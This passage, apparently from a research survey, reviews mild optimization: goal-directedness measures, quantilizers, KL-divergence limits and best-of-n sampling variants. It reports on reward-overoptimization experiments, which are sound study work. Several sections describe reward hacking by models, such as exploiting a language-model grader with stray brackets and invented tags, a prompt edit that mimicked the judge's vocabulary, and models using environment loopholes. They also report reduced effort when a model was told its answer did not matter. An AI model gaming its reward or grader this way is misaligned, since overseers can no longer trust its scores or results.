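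Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, treat this kind of ambiguity as fundamental. A mouse's behaviour may fit the goal of eating this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger. If a second mouse is competing for the cheese, each mouse's best choice depends on the other's, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more broadly that calling anything an agent requires arbitrary choices, such as where the agent ends and its environment begins. Designers could still fix those choices and compare systems on the same terms. However, they wanted the measure to give them a safe limit that carries over between environments, and a limit found in one would have no clear meaning in another.

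In practice, the score may be infeasible to calculate in large environments, because doing so requires running different policies in them. MacDermott and colleagues also point out that any deterministic system is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so scoring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little.

### Counting effort

Suppose one button produces the best possible world and another produces a taco. Both take the same effort to press, but Yudkowsky's measure assigns far more bits to the first. A commenter on his post complained that the measure doesn't account for the number of trials, and another later distinguished power, which is seen in the results, from effort, which depends on how the search works. Engineers can count effort in samples, steps or computing time without ranking outcomes, and they can enforce a limit on it exactly.

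Suppose an agent must measure the height of an 8-centimetre block with a ruler whose readings typically err by 10 percent, or 0.8 centimetres. Averaging four readings reduces the typical error to 0.4 centimetres, and averaging 16 reduces it to 0.2, so halving the error takes four times as many readings. A limit of 16 readings would stop the agent from measuring all day to get the height right to a hundredth of a millimetre.

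The effect of a limit on search steps depends on where the search starts. Sixteen steps of blind trial and error achieve little, but a well-trained network may produce in one step what once took a long search. Counting only the steps taken during use leaves out the effort spent in training, so a limit that is safe for one model may be unsafe for its successor.

Delegation is a more serious problem, as it is for satisficers. Arbital points out that building a hard-optimizing AI may take a capable agent little effort, so the agent could stay within its limit while the AI it built does the damage.

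### Tests on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that many measures confuse how hard a system tries with how able it is. They define goal-directedness as the share of its ability that a model uses:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

A model scores 2/3 if it builds a 17-centimetre tower when two random blocks would give 15 centimetres and full use of its measuring skill would give 18. The researchers estimated full-ability performance by testing each skill separately and simulating the combined task.

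In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on tasks with three to five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it built using a single measurement of each. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter, it built worse towers. Encouragement improved its performance, but not to the level it was capable of.

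A low score on these tasks indicates carelessness more than mildness, because a badly built tower fails the true objective as well as the proxy. The ranking of models stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score measures a real property of the models. But newer models have replaced those tested, and the researchers left out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current systems.

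Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, in grid mazes where they could calculate the best route. Its moves became less accurate as the mazes grew larger and more cluttered, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a maze contained a key but no door, the agent picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. Comparing the agent's moves with the best route counts these as errors, though the agent may have been drawn to something other than its assigned goal.

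The researchers also used probes, small models that read information from a larger model's internal activity, to recover a rough map of the maze and plans several moves long. After the model reasoned about its move, its activity contained less information about the map and more about the next step. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't show whether a system lacks a goal or lacks the ability to achieve it, or whether it behaves well only because doing so serves some other aim. Probes might eventually identify the goal that other measures need as an input, but so far they don't quantify how hard a system pursues it.

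### Limiting the length of a strategy

The last candidate limits how much an agent can specify. One critic of quantilizers has argued that they are effectively perfect optimizers that must describe their strategies in about log₂(1/q) bits, which is 10 bits for q = 1/1,024.

The best strategy that a 10-bit program can describe shows why the quantilizer does at least as well. If the base distribution picks programs at random, with each extra bit halving a program's chance, this strategy's base probability is within a constant factor of 1/1,024. A quantilizer with q slightly below that probability keeps only strategies that are at least as good.

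To see why the restricted optimizer does at least as well, suppose a pseudo-random generator draws a fixed list of strategies from the base distribution. There is a 98 percent chance that at least one of the first 4,096 is in the top 1/1,024. Specifying that strategy takes 12 bits for its position on the list, plus a fixed number of bits to describe the list itself.

The critic called quantilizers a failure on these grounds because people at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and were generally not satisfied with the idea.

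The argument is sound as a claim about capability, given its assumption about the base distribution, and it gives q a useful interpretation. A quantilizer with q of one in a million can do about as well as a perfect optimizer limited to 20 bits of optimization. Ten separate choices at q = 0.1 add up to 33 bits, which is equivalent to the factor of ten billion in Taylor's analysis.

However, this argument does not cover harm, and two agents with similar proxy scores can cause very different amounts of it. In the trading example, three bits are enough to number all five actions, so a perfect optimizer limited to three bits always causes the crash, while a quantilizer with q = 1/8 causes it eight times in a million.

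The difference comes from the code. Numbering the actions gives the crash a three-bit name, while its probability under the human trader corresponds to about 20 bits. If the optimizer instead had to use its three bits to pick one of eight new samples from the human trader's distribution, it would be doing best-of-8 sampling, which would also cause the crash about eight times in a million. A length limit therefore protects people only if the code gives short names to actions that a trusted source takes often. Such a code is a base distribution in another form, since giving an action an n-bit name amounts to giving it a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ.

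The critic's objection does apply to a quantilizer whose base distribution consists of random programs. A short program for a dangerous agent would have a substantial base probability, so Taylor's bound would offer little protection. Cohen and colleagues found a similar weakness in their idealized imitator, which also gives more weight to short programs.

| Measure | Does it need a known goal? | Can anyone compute it? | Could designers keep it low? |
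|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bits | Yes, at least a ranking of outcomes | Only where someone can count or weight the outcomes | Yes, given trusted weights |
| Flint's robustness | It needs a set of target states, which observation may reveal | Yes, for a chosen set of disturbances | Yes, but the system would also fail at ordinary obstacles |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | No, but it needs a choice of variables | In small environments | Yes, by making the agent act at random |
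| Search effort | No | Yes, by counting | Yes, with a hard limit, unless the agent delegates |
| Strategy length | No | Yes for the length of a message, no for its shortest possible description | Yes, by limiting output |

According to Arbital, the optimization done by anything an agent builds should count against the agent's own limit. Counting effort misses this optimization, and so does limiting length, since a short instruction can set a powerful helper to work. Yudkowsky's measure includes it because the measure depends only on the outcome. But for the same reason, it also counts help that already existed against the agent. Someone who buys a phone, for example, gets a result that took thousands of engineers to make possible, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked how the measure distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power. To count the helper an agent built but not the phone,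 designers would have to know what would have happened without the agent, so they would again need the default distribution.

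## Experiments that use KL divergence to measure optimization pressure

When every run starts from the same language model, researchers can plot each run's distance from that model against the quality of its outputs. Quality is harder to measure than distance, because paying people to judge outputs at hundreds of points in a run would be too expensive. Researchers usually use a large reward model instead.

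### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues used this design in 2022, in the study that most later work builds on. They treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of outputs, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

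The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set that model's gold score to zero. The fitted curves were

gold score under best-of-n = d(α − βd)

gold score under reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d).

Roughly, α describes how much of the proxy's gain is real and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain, and each method has its own values. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting model's quality at four times the KL divergence of its peak. The reinforcement learning curve declines more slowly, returning to that level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

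Larger proxies did better. Under reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant across proxy sizes while β shrank smoothly, so the researchers could predict the peak gold score from proxy size. The size of the language model being optimized mattered less than they expected. A model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is mildly reassuring about more capable systems, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

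Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would make the gold score rise more slowly but could not make it fall. Gao and colleagues think the score falls because optimization moves outputs away from those the proxy was trained on. For example, if all the long answers in the training data were also good, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

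Their result about the KL penalty is the most awkward one for mild optimization. Runs with different penalties all followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence. A stronger penalty made a run settle at a lower KL divergence, much as stopping it early would. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. The researchers therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning runs, though they warned that the finding might be sensitive to their training settings.

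### What later studies confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits *direct alignment* methods well. These methods train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

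Gao and colleagues found that more comparison data helped, but no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true reward of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the gain over the base model can be at most

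σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by just 37 percent.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-n sampling up to n = 8,192. The peak gold score grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but M and its square root fitted badly. The slow growth is therefore a firm result, although the researchers only selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

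Their theory allows for a curve that levels off without falling. The proxy in their proof scores each response by its expected true reward given the data, and extra optimization pressure on such a proxy leaves true reward unchanged. This matches the earlier result that an agent with ideal beliefs doesn't need mild optimization. Real reward models don't discount their scores this way for unfamiliar outputs.

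### Changing weights, selecting outputs and changing prompts

Developers can also optimize against a score without training, by selecting among outputs or by rewriting a prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these two methods with training, using a made-up system with five possible outputs.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
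| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base model's average true reward is about 0.31. Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Best-of-n sampling against this proxy first improves the true reward, which peaks at about 0.68 at n = 8, where the system returns c more than half the time. At n = 100 the true reward is 0.29, slightly worse than with no selection, and with larger n it approaches 0.10 as the system returns e more and more often.

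Wahi represents changes to a model's weights with the ideal KL-penalized policy, using an ever weaker penalty. The policy's true reward peaks at about 0.67 and drops to 0.40 at the weakest penalty tried. The stand-in for prompting can shift probability only in one fixed direction and by a limited amount. Its true reward ends at 0.60 because it can't reach the point where e dominates.

Whether prompting looks like the safest method depends on where the proxy's error lies. Proxy B overrates output a, which is useless but already makes up half of what the base model produces. With this proxy, selection and reweighting do harm from the start, and the prompting stand-in ends with a true reward of 0.04. The stand-in's limited range gives no protection here because a is within that range.

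The example proves that no method is always safer, but it can't show which one is safer in practice, because Wahi ran no new experiments on language models and the stand-in for prompting doesn't model how real prompts work. Wahi cites a case from a production system in which an automatic edit made a prompt imitate the vocabulary of the language model judging the system's explanations. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

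### Varying the KL coefficient

In recent experiments that vary the KL penalty's coefficient, β, some penalty usually helps when the reward is easy to exploit. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, the share of comparisons that the model's answers win. Capping the reward at a lower value had a similar effect.

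A weak KL penalty may fail completely. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarize Reddit posts and used a separate 8-billion-parameter model as the gold judge. They tried penalty coefficients of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. At 0.001, the gold score collapsed. At 0.01, it peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats and then declined. The final model from that run beat human-written summaries in 21 percent of comparisons, up from 16 percent before training.

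Ono and colleagues then kept the coefficient at 0.01 and changed how training used the reward. Their method gives less weight to an answer if a small change in the reward model would switch its rating between above and below average. The win rate rose to 60 percent, and the model reached an equal or better gold score with a fraction of the KL divergence. The same divergence can therefore yield a different gold score, although in this case the improvement came from using the reward more cautiously. With a coefficient of 0.001, the new method collapsed too.

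The KL penalty is less useful when the reward is already reliable. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) trained two Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems. A program checked the answers in some runs, and a small language model graded them in others. Without a penalty, a model learned to exploit the language model grader with stray brackets and invented formatting tags. The paper's alternative to the KL penalty, *gradient regularization*, steers training away from solutions where small changes to the model sharply change the reward. The table gives true accuracy after training.

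| Source of the reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty prevented a severe failure in the last row but lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points in the first. In the third row, its benefit is about as large as the variation between runs.

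Ackermann and colleagues also tried resetting the reference policy to the current model at regular intervals during summarization training. In theory, the best policy after i rounds is the one that a single penalty with coefficient β/i would produce. But Pythia 1B reached a higher gold score with resets than with any single coefficient they tried, so the path that training takes must matter as well as the optimum it approaches.

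In some settings the KL penalty makes little difference. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models in simulated environments whose rules contain loopholes, and found that a KL penalty changed the course of optimization "only marginally". This may be because the base model already uses the loopholes. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) analyses rewards that either accept or reject an answer. With such rewards, the ideal KL-penalized policy multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. Suppose a base model gives the correct answer 40 percent of the time and a wrong answer that the checker accepts 10 percent of the time. One in five accepted answers is then wrong, and that share is the same for every penalty coefficient. A stronger penalty only leaves more probability on answers that the checker rejects.

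Ordinary training departs from this ideal. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication questions with a faulty checker, and varied how many questions had the same wrong answer accepted. Before training, about 13 percent of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each error applied to a single question, training reduced this share to 2.5 percent, because every other question taught the model not to give that answer. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 questions, the share after training averaged 16 percent, but individual runs ranged from 2 to 56 percent. At three times the learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points. An error repeated across many questions is therefore more dangerous than the same number of scattered errors, and the KL coefficient doesn't reflect this difference.

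The coefficient β implies only a loose limit on KL divergence. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers an idealized training process whose reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 otherwise. If training starts from the reference policy, the divergence never exceeds (1 − initial acceptance rate)/β. With an acceptance rate of 40 percent and a coefficient of 0.01, that allows 60 nats. Even 6 nats would leave room for rare disasters, so at such coefficients the limit rules out almost nothing. The limit can guarantee that exploits stay rare only when they are rare in the base model and the allowed divergence is small.

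### Why equal divergence can mean unequal pressure

A harmless change of style can produce a large KL divergence. If a model opens half its answers with a greeting and training makes it do so every time, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Ten independent habits like this add up to 6.9 nats, more than best-of-1000 sampling, though the answers are no better or worse. A rare exploit can produce far less divergence than the greeting, as in the stock-trading example, and with heavy-tailed errors the divergence needed for a large gain in proxy reward can shrink toward zero.

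Divergence also grows with the length of the output, because it is summed over tokens (words or parts of words). At 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a divergence of 1 nat and a 10,000-token chain of reasoning has 100. A model that has only learned to write longer answers can therefore seem to be under more optimization pressure. Limiting the average divergence per token creates the opposite problem, because a long output can concentrate its total divergence in one place. A hundred nats would be enough to raise the probability of an event from about 1 in 10⁴³ to certainty.

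KL divergence also grows at very different rates under different methods. In the 2022 experiments, it grew with the logarithm of n under best-of-n and roughly with the square of the number of training steps under reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare methods. Best-of-n would need about 10⁴⁴ draws to reach 100 nats, the divergence at which Ono's gold score peaked. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues measured pressure by proxy score, though reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak gold score.

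Wahi's five outputs show that even the direction of the effect on true reward can differ. Best-of-8 against proxy A moves 1.1 nats from the base model and more than doubles the true reward, while the prompting stand-in for proxy B moves only 0.44 nats and reduces it to almost zero.

If the proxy's error always lies within a range of width M, a KL limit guarantees that the average error changes by at most M√(KL/2), as Wahi points out. At 0.02 nats this is a tenth of the range. At 2 nats it is the whole range, so the bound is uninformative for most of the experiments described here. The guarantee also depends on measuring divergence from the right starting point. When developers rewrite a prompt and then select among the outputs, the usual best-of-n formula gives the divergence from the model with the new prompt and leaves out the divergence caused by the rewrite.

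KL divergence is still useful for comparing runs of one method from the same starting model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers watch it closely during training, partly because a very large value can indicate a bug. The textbook also states that a larger KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence, but Gao and colleagues did not find this effect. The newer experiments don't settle the disagreement, because the clearest improvements at a given divergence came from changes other than a larger penalty.

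### What a gold reward can stand for

A gold reward model is a good substitute for one part of the real problem, in which a proxy learns a fixed standard imperfectly from limited data. It can also score enough responses to show the whole curve. Aouad and colleagues could score about a million, far more than people could have judged.

But the gold model is also a proxy for what people want. Gao and colleagues point out that their design leaves out the errors people make when labeling outputs, such as approving a robotic hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. A policy that earned a high gold-model score in the same way would look like a success. Reward models also tend to resemble each other, so a proxy may agree with its gold model more than it would with people.

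Access to the gold score can make a method look better than it would be in practice. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its gold win rate. This is fair for comparing methods, but developers without a gold model would have to find good settings some other way. The mathematics experiments need no stand-in for the truth because a program can check the answers, but designers most need a proxy for tasks that no program can check.

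The average gold score is also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters, which are the main concern of Taylor's bound. A summary that scores badly lowers the average only slightly, and nothing in these experiments corresponds to a market crash. The models of 2022 could not deliberately manipulate the reward model, either. Gao and colleagues expected that later systems might be able to, and warned that their curves could then stop holding.

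## Best-of-n sampling and inference-time search as working quantilizers

Best-of-n sampling is the closest thing to a quantilizer that developers run every day. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the most widely used ways to improve a model's answers at inference time, when the model is running with fixed weights. Its weakness is that the true score eventually falls as n grows, as Gao's experiments showed.

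### How close the two are

Describe each output by its score quantile u, which is the fraction of the base model's outputs that score no higher. If no two outputs tie, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base model. The best of n independent draws has a quantile of u or less only if all n draws do, and the chance of that is uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the selected output's quantile:

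n·u^(n−1).

The base model's density is 1 everywhere, so this is also the density ratio. It is highest at the top of the range, where it equals n. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, start from the same density. The average quantile is n/(n + 1), which is also the chance that the selected output beats a fresh draw from the base model. The KL divergence is the average of log[n·u^(n−1)], or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of n draws, log u averages −1/n, so

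KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For a quantilizer, the largest density ratio is 1/q, the KL divergence is log(1/q) and the average quantile is 1 − q/2. The table compares the two methods at n = 16.

| Method | Largest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Average quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 1.84 | 0.941 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/16 | 16 | 2.77 | 0.969 |
| Quantilizer with the same KL divergence, q ≈ 0.16 | 6.3 | 1.84 | 0.920 |
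| Quantilizer with the same average quantile, q = 2/17 | 8.5 | 2.14 | 0.941 |
| Highest average quantile possible at 1.84 nats | 17.0 | 1.84 | 0.941 |

Best-of-16 does worse than the quantilizer with the same cap because its output falls outside the top sixteenth 36 percent of the time. For any large n, a quantilizer needs only about half the cap to reach the same average quantile, so best-of-n leaves people about twice as exposed as necessary to rare harms that nobody foresaw. Judged by KL divergence, though, best-of-n is almost optimal. Gui and colleagues found that no policy with the same divergence has a win rate against the base model more than one percentage point higher.

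The KL formula is exact only when there are no ties. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out that it is an upper bound when there are few possible outputs. In the five-action stock-trading example, best-of-16 diverges from the human trader by 1.70 nats. The expected true value of best-of-n rises from 3.35 at n = 1 to about 7.9 at n = 13, then falls to roughly zero at n = 100 and −90 at n = 1,000.

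The cap of n doesn't depend on the scores. A method that returns one of n independent draws can return a given output only if some draw produced it, and the chance of that is at most n times the output's base probability. Taylor's cost bound therefore holds for best-of-n with n in place of 1/q, even if the reward model is very inaccurate. The same argument covers any other rule for choosing among the n draws, so designers can optimize less aggressively and keep the guarantee. For example, drawing 160 outputs and picking one at random from the ten best keeps the cap at 16 and raises the average quantile to 0.966, close to that of a true quantilizer.

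### Softer and randomized selection

*Soft best-of-n* replaces the final choice with a weighted lottery:

1. Draw n outputs from the base model.
2. Score each one with the proxy.
3. Return one of them at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/T).

The temperature T controls how strongly the selection favours high scores. As T approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n, and at a very high temperature it returns a random draw from the base model. As the number of draws grows, it approaches the ideal KL-penalized policy, where T is the strength of the penalty.

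*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that if scores lie between 0 and 1, the ideal policy's divergence from soft best-of-n is at most sinh²(1/(2T))/n nats. This bound is 0.09 nats at T = 0.5 and n = 16. Guaranteeing the same accuracy at T = 0.1 would take about 64,000 draws. The paper also gives an example with three possible outputs in which ordinary best-of-n stays clearly short of the best trade-off between reward and divergence until n is about 50, while soft best-of-n stays near it throughout. This finding is compatible with Gui's near-optimality result because that result is based on the ranks of outputs and assumes a great many possible outputs.

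Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove a limit on the KL divergence of soft best-of-n that is more useful for safety. Their argument also limits the density ratio, which for scores between 0 and 1 can be at most

n / [1 + (n − 1) exp(−1/T)].

At T = 0.5, this is 5.3 for 16 draws and 7.3 for 1,000 draws, and it never exceeds e², or about 7.4. A developer can therefore set the cap with the temperature and use as much computing time as they like. As with the KL penalty, this works only for bounded scores.

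Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which randomizes the number of draws:

1. Draw a whole number from a Poisson distribution with average μ, and add 1.
2. Draw that many outputs from the base model.
3. Return the one with the highest proxy score.

Under Best-of-Poisson, the selected quantile u has density (μu + 1)·exp[μ(u − 1)], so the largest density ratio is μ + 1. For any given average quantile, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum. Ordinary best-of-n is so close to that minimum at n = 16 that the improvement matters only for small n. Best-of-Poisson is convenient mainly because μ can take any positive value, which lets designers adjust optimization pressure smoothly.

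### Finding the point where selection starts to hurt

Khalaf and colleagues also offer HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing n, μ or the temperature. It requires a sample of outputs with both a proxy score and a true score, perhaps from an expensive judge.

1. Convert the proxy scores to quantiles.
2. Use the known density of the selected quantile to calculate how the average true score would change if selection became slightly stronger.
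3. Find the strength at which that change is zero.

For best-of-n, step 3 means solving ∫ r(u)(1 + n log u)u^(n−1) du = 0 for n, where r(u) is the true reward at quantile u. In the paper's toy example, r(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so the true reward rises over most of the range and falls sharply at the very top. The solution is n ≈ 12.5. With rewards scaled so that the best output is worth 1, the average true reward rises from 0.19 at n = 1 to 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, then falls to 0.32 at n = 80.

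The method relies on a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. This can't be true in general. Suppose true reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.1 percent, and 0 for all others. The average true reward rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45 and is back at 0.63 by n = 1,000. A search for a single turning point could return the low point near n = 45. The theorem's conclusion does hold if true reward rises with the proxy quantile and then falls only once. This may be common, but designers would have to check.

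Rare disasters are a bigger problem. If the calibration sample happened to contain no market crash, HedgeTune would recommend no limit on n.

In the first of two experiments, Khalaf and colleagues had Pythia 1.4B write 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and treated a reward model's scores as the true reward. They built the proxy by reversing the order of the top slice of those scores. Even when they reversed only the top 5 percent, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature earned about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. This shows that soft best-of-n works on an error the researchers introduced deliberately.

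The second experiment used proxies whose errors arose in training. The researchers trained small Pythia reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a larger reward model, AlpacaRM, and corrupted 25 percent of the labels in half the runs. They then used each proxy to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true score rose and then fell, and tuning the temperature kept it at the peak. In others, the proxy disagreed with the true score from the start, and the best setting was no selection.

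Aminian and colleagues tested how much the quality of the reward model matters. OLMo-2 1B answered prompts designed to provoke unsafe responses, and a language model's judgments were treated as ground truth. With a weak reward model, Beaver 7B, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft selection reduced the damage. Their theory also supports soft selection, but less conclusively, because it compares upper bounds on each method's loss. A smaller upper bound for soft selection doesn't prove that it does better in any particular case.

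### A pessimistic alternative

Huang and colleagues study how good an answer any sampling method can guarantee when the reward model is imperfect. Their result depends on the reward model's root-mean-square error ε on the base model's outputs and on *coverage*, C, which is the density ratio of an ideal policy to the base model, averaged over the ideal policy's outputs. If 1 percent of a model's answers are correct, a policy that gives only those answers, in their original proportions, has C = 100.

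With true rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-n falls short of the ideal policy by at most a constant times

C log(1/ε)/n + ε√n.

As n grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer, while the second grows because selection favours outputs whose scores are wrong. An average error of 0.01 across the base model's outputs can become 0.07 among the outputs that best-of-100 selects, and 0.7 among those that best-of-10,000 selects.

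Even with the best choice of n, the loss from best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's error. No method can guarantee a loss below ε√C/4, but a better method can match that limit up to a constant factor. If the reward model's error fell to an eighth, that method's guaranteed loss would also fall to an eighth, while best-of-n's would fall only to about a quarter. Best-of-n does worse because n has to be large enough to find good answers but small enough to limit the effect of scoring errors.

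The alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives those jobs to separate settings. The number of draws is N, and β controls how cautious the method is.

1. Draw N outputs and score them.
2. Find a cut-off such that the average over all N outputs of max(0, (score − cut-off)/β) is 1. This quantity is each output's weight.
3. Draw outputs again, and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight any score could earn.
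4. Return the first accepted output. If none is accepted after N tries, return one more ordinary draw.

This is a quantilizer whose weight rises linearly with the score, starting from zero at the cut-off. If the scores are evenly spread and the largest density ratio is 16, the method keeps the top eighth of outputs and has an average quantile of 0.958, compared with 0.969 for the standard quantilizer and 0.941 for best-of-16.

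The largest weight is roughly the maximum score divided by β, regardless of N. Extra draws only estimate the cutoff more precisely and make the method more likely to accept a sample. Quality can still fall as N grows if it starts above the method's guarantee, but it can't fall below the guarantee. The method also needs far fewer draws than simulating the ideal KL-penalized policy in the same way. With scores up to 1 and β = 0.1, simulating that policy can take more than 22,000 draws, while the pessimistic method takes tens.

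Huang and colleagues tested both methods with 8,192 samples from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on two mathematics benchmarks and the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Each cell shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the base model, first for best-of-n and then for the pessimistic method.

| Task | OASST, 1.4 billion | Gemma-RM, 2 billion | Llama-RM, 3 billion | ArmoRM, 7 billion |
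|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −5.6 / 0.9 | 4.1 / 5.6 | 12.1 / 12.0 | 13.1 / 12.4 |
| MMLU | −5.6 / −0.7 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 16.2 / 21.1 |
| MATH (harder problems) | 3.3 / 3.4 | 15.4 / 18.4 | 41.7 / 41.5 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

The clearest difference is in the first cell, where best-of-n with the smallest reward model did worse than no selection and the pessimistic method avoided the loss. Most of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers chose its best β but gave best-of-n a fixed and very large n. Huang and colleagues suggest that best-of-n holds up well because answers to these tasks are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that it is nearly optimal in such cases. They expect a larger gap on tasks such as judging whole proofs, which they did not test.

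### Does quantilizing a language model help?

Adam Jermyn doubts that these methods offer much safety. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, he considers a model trained on human text and prompted to describe how a good person would do some task. A single sample is about as safe and as capable as a good person. It won't take over the world or solve quantum chemistry, because both are unlikely under the base distribution.

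Drawing more samples and keeping the best makes a model more capable by selecting less typical outputs. The model might imitate a biologist more brilliant than any who is likely to exist, or a real biologist having the best insight of their life. It might also imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful. He could not see how Taylor's targeted-impact variant would avoid this, and he asked readers for help.

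Jermyn also objects to how much compute sampling requires. Choosing the best of 1/q samples adds about log₂(1/q) bits of optimization, so ten bits take about a thousand samples and twenty bits take about a million. He thinks developers would gain more by training a larger model for longer.

One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate people, not safer than the imitator. They suit tasks where the base distribution is safe and a little filtering is enough. The same commenter considered the trade-off Jermyn described less important than the risk that the training data are unsafe. Another commenter pointed out that the guarantee fails if the hidden cost of an action has no upper limit, and Jermyn agreed that useful limits are doubtful. Strictly, Taylor's bound requires a limit only on the average cost under the base distribution, but rare disasters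 make that average hard to estimate.

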